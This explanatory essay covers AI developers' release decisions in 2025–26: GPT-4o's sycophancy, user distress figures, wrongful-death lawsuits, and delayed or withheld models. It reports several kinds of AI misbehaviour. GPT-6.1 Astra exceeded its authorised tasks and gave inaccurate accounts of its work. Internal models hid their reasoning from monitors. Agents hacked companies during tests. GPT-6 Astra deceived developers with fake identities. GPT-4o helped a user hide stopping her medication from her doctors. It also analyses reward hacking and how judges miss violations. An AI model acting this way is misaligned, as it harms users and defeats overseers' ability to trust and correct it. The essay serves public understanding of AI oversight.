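GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. OpenAI described it as "less effusively agreeable". That October, the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and found GPT-5 safer. It was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition, but it still failed to notice harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

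Many users hated the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. They called GPT-5 cold, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI had planned to shut down GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but within days Altman agreed to keep it for paying subscribers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that he also said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

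OpenAI had reasons to listen to the users who protested GPT-4o's removal. It had suddenly removed a product that subscribers were paying for, and some of them needed time to move creative work to a different model. Suddenly losing a chatbot can also hurt someone who depends on it for company. But the users most attached to GPT-4o were also the group most likely to include people it was harming, and their protest couldn't show which of them were better off with it. OpenAI could have given subscribers a fixed period to adjust, but it kept the model for six months.

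### Signs of distress among users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gave the company's first estimates of how often users showed signs of distress. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported that autumn.

| What OpenAI counted | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
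|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. OpenAI's attachment group included only people who showed signs of becoming attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, not everyone who enjoys talking to ChatGPT.

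OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change these estimates a great deal. The reason is clear from a formula for what a detector reports:

$$\text{measured share} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the true share of users who show the sign, $s$ is the share of those users that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of other users that it flags by mistake. Suppose $p$ is 0.03%, $s$ is 80% and $f$ is 0.05%. The detector would report about 0.07%, more than twice the true share, although it wrongly flags only one in 2,000 of the users who don't show the sign. A detector that misses many cases would instead report too low a share. OpenAI did not publish $s$ or $f$ with its estimates.

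Even exact figures would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed. Some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. To estimate the harm, OpenAI would need to know how these people would have fared with a different model or without one. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Such cases show how serious the harm might be, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, because reporters can't find every case.

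The same post contained better evidence about the models. More than 170 clinicians had helped OpenAI write and judge answers. They found that in difficult conversations, the updated GPT-5 gave fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o: 39% fewer on mental health, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of judgements, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the improvement was large in all three areas.

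On OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the August version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of answer 27% of the time, and the October update raised that to 92%. OpenAI chose hard cases for the test, so neither figure describes ordinary use. But the August result means that a less flattering model could still respond badly to a person in crisis.

### Two growth drives

Turley told all employees in October that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four people with access to its Slack. He declared a "Code Orange" and said that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had used the same label that spring for its effort to deal with sycophancy.

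In December Altman declared a "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3. He called for better use of user signals and told staff to pause side projects, such as the Sora video generator, for eight weeks to concentrate on ChatGPT, the Wall Street Journal reported. He also wanted more personalisation, which lets the chatbot draw on earlier conversations and imitate a user's tone. Some doctors and victims' advocates thought that feature had made some users' mental health problems worse.

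OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that month. Executives overruled some employees who had asked for a delay to improve the model, which shows that competition could still outweigh such requests. The Journal did not report that these employees had found a danger to users, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise to block launches over bad behaviour.

A company can gain users by making a chatbot faster, more accurate or easier to use, and Altman's plans included greater speed. OpenAI called its aim "healthy engagement" and said people returned because ChatGPT was useful. But people who return for help with work and people who can't stop talking to the chatbot count equally toward a target for daily users.

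### The OpenAI–MIT study of heavy use

Before the April update, OpenAI had helped run a study of heavy chatbot use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

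The participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that is excessive or compulsive. The main analysis had roughly this form:

$$Y_{\text{end}} = a + b\,Y_{\text{start}} + c\,T + \text{group} + \text{age} + \text{gender}$$

$Y$ is one of the four scores, $T$ is the average time a person spent with ChatGPT each day, and "group" stands for the effects of the assigned mode and topic. $c$ shows how the final score differed with daily use, after adjusting for the other terms in the formula. People who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, spent less time with others, and had higher scores for dependence and problematic use. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce relationships as strong as these four (p < 0.0001).

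These associations do not prove that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, because the participants chose how long to talk. Someone who goes through a breakup in the second week, for example, may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, so $c$ would suggest harm even if the chatbot had done none. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't solve this, because the breakup came later. To measure the effect of heavy use directly, researchers would have to assign different amounts of use at random.

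The randomly assigned groups give better evidence about voice and text. For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, but these advantages faded with heavier use. However, voice users chose to talk for longer, averaging 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day depending on the voice, compared with 4.4 for text users, so comparing people with equal use may leave out part of voice's effect.

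The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain why loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly on average over the four weeks. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, far less than the many hours some people in the Times's cases spent. The study didn't compare a flattering model with a candid one, so it could not test whether sycophancy made the effects of heavy use worse.

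In a parallel study, OpenAI automatically analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes emotional use as rare and concentrated in a small group, so averages across the whole service can hide it. The researchers warned that neither study had yet been peer reviewed and that both covered only English conversations with people in the United States.

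Still, the trial gave OpenAI a good reason not to treat more use as a clear sign of benefit. The paper by Fang and colleagues is dated 25 March 2025, and a month later daily return visits counted in favour of HH.

### GPT-4o's retirement

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now supported creative work better and had settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

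The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o, since most users were not subscribers and couldn't choose the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez calculated that it represented about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its 800 million weekly users, the number would be 800,000.

Users protested again, sending thousands of messages during a live podcast on which Altman appeared. Some tried to reproduce the model's manner on their own computers, using answers from GPT-4o through the API. This time OpenAI went ahead with the removal, though business customers kept GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

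### The lawsuits

Families and users have sued OpenAI over deaths and mental health crises that they blame on ChatGPT. Most of the suits concern GPT-4o as a whole, because HH was public for only about four days. Some plaintiffs challenge the decision to launch GPT-4o in May 2024.

IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports the plaintiffs' claim that Altman ordered GPT-4o's release for 13 May 2024 after learning that Google would present its Gemini model on 14 May. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety testing into one week, that its preparedness team later admitted the process had been "squeezed", and that several senior safety researchers resigned in protest.

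If a court accepts this account, it would be strong evidence that OpenAI put competition before caution. The plaintiffs would still have to connect the shortened testing to the harm. Even a year later, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so the planned months of testing might have missed it too. More time could also have helped informally, as people got to know the model. When outside testers tried GPT-4o's more humanlike voice mode in 2024, some told the chatbot "I'll miss you" at the end.

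The plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, told the Times that some of the harm "was foreseen". In 2020, she had tested an earlier model on questions about suicide and eating disorders, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. At the time, OpenAI employees were debating whether to let Replika, which offers chatbot companions, use their models.

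The best-known suit concerns Adam Raine, a California teenager who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. After his parents sued in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

Another lawsuit concerns the months when OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to subscribers. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026, the day before the model left ChatGPT. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan to stop taking her seizure medicine over about 25 days and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they point out that OpenAI's Model Spec set a firm limit on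 reproducing copyrighted text but gave its guidance on medical advice less authority. They argue that the company knew how to build a firm limit and should have built one for prescriptions. However, a total ban on advice about prescriptions could also stop a chatbot from warning someone not to quit a medicine suddenly.

OpenAI called Wan's death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that she had used a model it had since discontinued. It says that nobody yet knows to what extent chatbots cause such crises, or whether the people affected would have become ill anyway. It also says that it works with mental health experts and sends some sensitive conversations to safer models. These measures may protect users now, but they don't show whether GPT-4o was safe enough when those people used it.

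The main group of cases is in San Francisco. On 30 January 2026 a judge ordered them coordinated so that one court could handle shared evidence and legal questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while other reports counted 12. The plaintiffs rely largely on product liability, the law on harm from defective products. They argue that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. By June there were at least 18 related suits, and in August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

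A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case because his mother's estate was already suing in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He found the two cases different enough for both to continue, but did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

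State governments followed, with Florida suing in June 2026 and eight more states filing separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the states' claims resemble those in their recently settled dispute with Meta. The same week, lawyers for a 15-year-old boy's family and for two people who say ChatGPT made them psychotic filed three more suits in San Francisco.

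The families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026.

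## Delaying, restricting or withholding a model

OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o only after it had reached users. A developer that finds a fault earlier can delay or cancel the release, limit who gets the model, sell it with stronger safeguards or keep it for its own staff. Whether an option helps depends on the fault. Limiting access can keep criminals from using a model that helps with hacking, but it does little for a trusted customer whose model ignores instructions.

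### Five options short of a full release

Developers used every one of these options in 2026.

| Option | Case from 2026 | Cost to the company or its customers |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra for several weeks | Lost training time and a later launch |
| Limited access | OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cyber features for a small group of testers | Fewer buyers, and weaker tools for security staff outside the group |
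| Stronger safeguards | Anthropic sells one model as Fable and as Mythos, with different safeguards | Two versions to test and maintain |
| Internal use only | Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models for mathematics | No sales of the model itself |
| Cancellation | OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new flagship for its developer conference, and users who threatened to leave |

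The costs of delaying a model are hard to measure, because nobody can observe what it would have earned if its developer had released it on time.

### GPT-6 Astra's delay and restricted features

In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra but said it would still release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risks. The pause in training lasted just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. OpenAI used the delay to strengthen and test its protections against customers misusing Astra for cyberattacks and against unauthorised actions by the model.

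Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI released it in steps, beginning on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access program got the model first, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers within days. OpenAI limited the strongest cybersecurity features to a small group of trusted testers.

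A hospital's security staff and a blackmailer may send the model the same request, but a company that vets its customers can consider who sent it as well as how it is worded. Restricting access mainly disadvantages honest security workers outside the vetted group, who must defend their systems with weaker tools than OpenAI could have sold them.

### Mythos, Fable and Muse

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In October Dario Amodei wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches, a personal blog that is very critical of Anthropic. Few executives have given even a rough estimate of such a loss. Amodei had an interest in making the loss sound large, and outsiders don't know how far ahead Anthropic was.

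The blog also reports that in April Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous for the public, and that an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement. If so, at least some people got past the restriction almost immediately. A developer that limits access has to protect every account and computer through which someone could reach the model.

Anthropic later began selling one model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards. In the misuse formula from the section on approval, both versions have the same ability ($c$), but they can differ in how often the tuned model complies ($t$) and how often the filters miss an exchange ($f$). Suppose $c$ is 60% and $t$ is 2% for both versions, but $f$ is 5% for one and 50% for the other. An attacker would succeed in 0.06% of attempts with the first version and 0.6% with the second. A company could offer the riskier version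 only to vetted customers and sell the other to everyone.

Separate names also help customers see that Fable and Mythos are different products. But a test result for one may not hold for the other where the safeguards affect the answer.

Meta delayed a model in its Muse series. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited safety and security concerns. He implied, however, that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists an August incident in which Muse hacked another company during a cybersecurity test by the start-up Irregular. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access. It is unclear whether this incident contributed to the delay.

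### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release, and the company confirmed this the same day, one day before its annual developer conference.

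Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about its work. According to the Journal's account, which Rai summarises, internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back for instructions.

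These faults are worse together. Suppose the café owner asks the model to tidy her accounts, and it finds that an invoice is missing. It uses a password saved on her computer to log in to the supplier's website, downloads the invoice and reports only that the accounts now balance. She never permitted the login, and the incomplete report keeps her from finding out. Next time, the model might use a password to change something.

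GPT-6 Astra had reported its work much more honestly than GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-6.1 regressed in an area that OpenAI had only recently improved. Jain's statement included no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much it regressed or how close it came to passing.

Customers still had access to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had added two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and a spokesperson promised more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Customers who had expected a new Astra in October therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer, depending on the planned release date.

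Withholding a model also leaves people using the previous one, which may have its own faults. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the UK AI Security Institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra the same day OpenAI confirmed it had cancelled Astra 6.1. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Cancelling Astra 6.1 prevented a regression, but the existing risk from GPT-6 Astra remained.

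Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks no private company should make it. The best model brings in customers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic after the news. A competitor could exploit the delay, and companies that are behind have even stronger reasons to release a doubtful model. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

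The episode shows that a company can withhold a model to its own disadvantage even when no law requires it to. Jackson worries that nothing guarantees the same choice next time, when the company may be further behind or its leaders less cautious. With a government regulator, the decision would no longer depend on the company's goodwill, but the regulator would need staff who can judge the evidence quickly, and most of that evidence would still come from the developer.

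### Whether more tuning could have repaired it

Jackson reports that OpenAI planned to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the model's failings. OpenAI probably expected changes in post-training to solve most of the problem, since the plan would make little sense if it blamed the base model.

Jain said such changes are difficult because OpenAI wants a model to stay within its scope but also to avoid "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes hard. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The training that taught it to persist may also have taught it to ignore limits, although OpenAI has not confirmed this.

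A simplified reward shows when further tuning would help. Suppose a model earns 1 for finishing a task and 0.3 for stopping to ask the user. A judge subtracts a penalty $k$ whenever it thinks the model has exceeded its authority. The judge notices a real violation with probability $d$, and mistakes legitimate persistence, such as trying a second search tool, for a violation with probability $f$. The average rewards are

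$$R_{\text{violation}} = 1 - dk, \qquad R_{\text{persistence}} = 1 - fk, \qquad R_{\text{asking}} = 0.3$$

The developer wants asking to beat a violation, and legitimate persistence to beat asking. Both are true only if

$$\frac{0.7}{d} < k < \frac{0.7}{f}$$

If the judge detects half of all violations and wrongly penalises 10% of legitimate persistence, any penalty between 1.4 and 7 works. With a smaller penalty the model breaks limits, and with a larger one it gives up too easily.

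Suppose the judge sees mainly the model's own report, and that report omits violations. If $d$ falls to 10%, the lower limit rises to 7 and no penalty works. More tuning with the same judge would only exchange one fault for the other. It could also make the dishonesty worse, because a violation that the judge never detects keeps its full reward of 1.

Preference tuning is more likely to work if the judge sees a complete log of the model's actions. The judge can then compare two attempts at the café owner's accounts and prefer the one in which the model asked before using her password. It can also check each claim in the model's reports against the log. The developer also needs to include examples in which the model was right to persist, or the model will learn that stopping is always safe.

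Even a complete log may not be enough for a very capable model. Business Today's *Stop training new models*, summarising a November Axios report, explains that such models get better at manipulating the rewards in reinforcement learning, for instance by bypassing a safety restriction to score higher. A judge can't penalise a manipulation until someone has noticed it.

In its post of 18 November, OpenAI said it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they needed more time to meet its safety standards. It said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which would slow its releases. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived seven weeks after the cancellation, which is consistent with a repair in post-training, since a new base model usually takes longer. But OpenAI could have started work on GPT-6.2 earlier, and it has not published how much of the difference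 between the two models came from preference tuning.

### Anthropic's three measures of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It announced three measures that apply at different stages of a model's life cycle, which some reports confused with one another. For example, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a delay to training, although its headline refers to a release.

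| Measure | What it holds up | What continues | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused releases | General release of some new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Until Anthropic can detect and prevent misuse better |
| Later training run | The first training run of the next model | Smaller internal research projects | From November to January, or longer |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model in research on making future models more capable | Work on alignment, security and safety | 14 days after each such model finishes training |

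Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has paused the release of only some of its existing models. According to Scripps News, Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models, both internally and commercially, had led to "costly delays". As with GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic may be able to solve the problem by improving its filters and monitoring without changing the model.

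*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for a future model by at least six weeks to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei, the CEO, said no security incident had caused the delay. He called it very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

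He also said he could postpone the run again "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving well over 100 more. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computers for its most sensitive weights. It was also reviewing its training data to improve alignment.

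Security matters to every option in the first table. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without Anthropic's filters or its limits on customers. A company that withholds a model but fails to secure the weights may keep it only from honest customers.

The 14-day wait applies after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", and does not by itself delay customers' access. It is meant as a small first step towards preventing AI systems from building better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei called it an experiment. He wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve its successors. A company that waited that long alone would lose research time to its competitors, but a law could make them wait too.

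### Whether outsiders can check a delay

The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides when it is satisfied with its own progress. For the 14-day wait, the company decides which research counts as capabilities and which counts as safety, and the blog found no provision in the essay for anyone to check the wait or publish a record of it.

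Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing products during this time, and to a customer neither seemed to have slowed much. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI was selling a new Astra within two months of cancelling GPT-6.1.

Anthropic never promised to stop all launches, so these releases don't contradict its announcement. But they limit what an outsider can infer from the word "pause", because a company that postpones one model while selling another loses less than one that stops selling new models.

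The companies propose to address the problem of verification by letting independent evaluators work inside them. Amodei wrote in September that these evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Altman committed OpenAI to the same idea. Amodei also conceded that in Anthropic's long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

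An evaluator with enough access could check much of what Anthropic announced. Dated plans would show whether the company had intended to start training in November, and computer records would show when training began. Records of research jobs could show whether anyone used a new model for capability research during the 14 days. The reason a date moved would be harder to establish, because software projects often run late and a company could describe an ordinary delay as caution.

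So far the access has been narrower than that. The research organisation METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic then removed from METR's public report most of the evidence METR found most informative. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but thinks it has not been fully kept, partly because both companies have commercial secrets to protect.

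Even without an evaluator, the delay to training has some support, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts for that reason that some delay occurred. The 14-day wait has no comparable support yet. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants regulators to have the power to stop the training or deployment of models that fail safety requirements.

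GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to check in one respect, because outsiders could see that it was not released in October. They still have to rely on OpenAI's statements and the Journal's reporting for the reason.

### Keeping a model inside the company

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether some future models should ever leave the company, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders thought the companies could fix the safety problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit first.

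The staff had two main technical worries. Reinforcement learning can teach a capable model to exploit its reward, as in the example of the hidden violation. The most advanced internal models also concealed their reasoning more often, and sometimes gave explanations that seemed meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. A developer that relies on written reasoning to detect bad behaviour could miss that behaviour in tests and in use.

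Keeping such a model inside the company reduces the number of people it can affect. A model that seriously exceeds its authority once in 100,000 tasks would do so about 100 times a day if customers gave it ten million tasks daily. If employees gave it 20,000 tasks a day, it would do so about once every five days, and staff could examine each case. However, employees may give the model access to the company's code, computers and the training of its successors, so a single case could do more damage.

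Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and incidents in 2026 support this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic searched 141,000 of its evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May. The harm in each case occurred during testing, so withholding the model from customers would not have prevented it.

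An internal version of a model can be more dangerous than the released one, because it may run without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI tested its safeguards again after the Hugging Face attack and concluded that those in its products at the time would have prevented the attack. If the company's own assessment is right, the agents in the test had more freedom than a paying customer's agents would have had.

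OpenAI has since changed how it contains its models. It now believes that training the most advanced ones responsibly requires keeping them off the live internet. It monitors every internal use that involves tools, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the isolated systems so that staff can find weaknesses. These measures make internal use safer than it was in July, and they also show how much protection a model needs before anyone outside the company can use it.

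A company can keep using a withheld model internally to write code and improve the next model. This is another drawback for the public, because the company's abilities may grow while outsiders judge the technology by older products. Anthropic's wait addresses this for only 14 days per model.

Exame (2026) stresses that neither company has decided to withhold its whole next generation. It also notes that two days before the Axios report, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people can control them reliably. His proposal did not commit OpenAI to stop.

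Another option under discussion is to offer the strongest models only through applications for business, science and mathematics. People could then benefit from a model's work without having full use of the model. For example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with help from a research version of Claude. The communities around Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, said they had formally verified the proof.

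This arrangement suits formal proofs unusually well because a program can check each step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. Advice on a merger or a medical treatment can't be checked this way, and the company would still have to run the model to produce it.

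## Telling commercial, reputational and safety motives apart

A company that withholds a model may want to protect the public, avoid bad press or keep customers who would leave over a faulty product. Its announcement could look the same in all three cases. Most decisions about tuning and release serve several motives at once, so they reveal little about any one of them. An outsider learns more from choices that serve one motive but not another.

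### What each motive predicts

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a decision should change an outsider's mind:

$$\frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(R \mid D)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(D \mid R)}$$

$D$ is the decision. $S$ is the hypothesis that the company wants to prevent harm even if nobody would notice it, and $R$ is the hypothesis that it cares only about revenue and reputation. The last fraction compares how likely the decision is under each hypothesis.

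Suppose a chatbot insults a journalist and the company fixes the fault. If a company with a safety motive would do this 95% of the time and one without it 90% of the time, the fix multiplies the odds of a safety motive by only about 1.06, so an outsider learns almost nothing from it. Suppose instead that staff find the chatbot gives slightly wrong doses of a medicine, and no patient has connected an illness with it. If a company with a safety motive would pay for a repair in 60% of such cases and one without it in 10%, a repair multiplies the odds of a safety motive by six. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the cases is general, because only a safety motive gives a company reason to spend money preventing harm that nobody will trace.

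Harm to third parties also helps tell the motives apart, for a similar reason. Suppose the café owner borrows her sister's savings because the chatbot praised her plan. The sister isn't a customer and never sees the conversation, so the company has almost no commercial reason to count her loss, and a reputational one only if her story becomes public. A company motivated by safety would count her loss as much as the owner's.

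A company that cares only about revenue will delay a model if it expects releasing it with a fault to cost more than the sales lost by waiting. A company that wants to look careful will prefer a delay that people hear about. A company motivated by safety will be more willing to delay when the danger is greater, whether or not anyone hears about it. A long, expensive and unannounced delay would therefore be the best evidence of a safety motive, but outsiders seldom learn of such delays.

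The test can mislead, because a far-sighted company might protect strangers to avoid lawsuits and regulation years later, and a company that sincerely wants to prevent harm can release a bad model by mistake. People inside a company also want different things, so a decision may reflect only who won the argument.

### The test applied to known decisions

The table records whether each motive favoured a decision when the company made it. These are judgements from public evidence, and some are open to dispute.

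| Decision | Revenue | Reputation | Safety | What an outsider can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tunes GPT-3 to follow instructions | For | For | For | Nothing about motives |
| OpenAI launches the April 2025 GPT-4o update | For | Unclear | Against | Users' reactions outweighed testers' doubts, or staff misjudged the harm |
| OpenAI withdraws that update | Mixed | For | For | Little, because public complaints could explain it |
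| OpenAI withdraws a new o4-mini after a rise in content flags | Little either way | Little either way | For | Some safety motive, if outsiders had not noticed the fault |
| OpenAI brings GPT-4o back for subscribers | For | For | Mixed | Subscribers' protests mattered more than the risk to dependent users |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | For | Against | Disputed | It accepted criticism to avoid falling behind |
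| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Against | For | For | Short-term revenue was not decisive |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release | Mixed | For | For | Little, because business customers also dislike a model that exceeds its instructions |
| Anthropic postpones its next training run | Against, but later | For | For | It accepted a future cost, for safety, reputation or both |

None of these decisions had a clear safety reason for it and both commercial and reputational reasons against it. Such decisions may still happen, but outsiders mostly know about decisions that a company announced or reporters uncovered, and a company usually has a reputational reason to announce the careful ones.

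### Rewarding what the company can measure

Staff can want to protect users and still neglect them if the company rewards something else. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard economic explanation in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them well. A bigger bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, even if the employer values all the tasks equally. One of their examples is a teacher who spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking because their pay depends on test scores. The best contract may have a small bonus or none, even if the test accurately measures the skills it covers.

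A simplified example shows the effect. A team has 100 working days to divide between making answers more appealing, which the A/B test measures, and making them more candid, which it doesn't. With $a$ days on appeal and $u$ days on candour, the real value of the work is

$$V = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{u}, \qquad a + u = 100$$

The company rewards the team for $\sqrt{a} + w\sqrt{u}$, where $w$ is the weight it manages to put on candour. Because of the square roots, each extra day on a task adds less than the one before. The team's reward is highest when $u/a = w^2$.

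| Weight on candour ($w$) | Days on appeal | Days on candour | Measured result ($\sqrt{a}$) | Real value ($V$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

When the weight falls from 1 to 0, the measured result improves by 41% while the real value falls by 29%. Managers who see only the measured result would think the team had done very well.

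OpenAI had strong measures of appeal while developing GPT-4o. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Low reposted, employees could see daily user numbers on internal dashboards, and the company promoted GPT-4o's contribution to those numbers in staff meetings and on Slack. OpenAI also calculated a "win rate" from side-by-side comparisons. It had no release test for sycophancy at the time of the April 2025 update.

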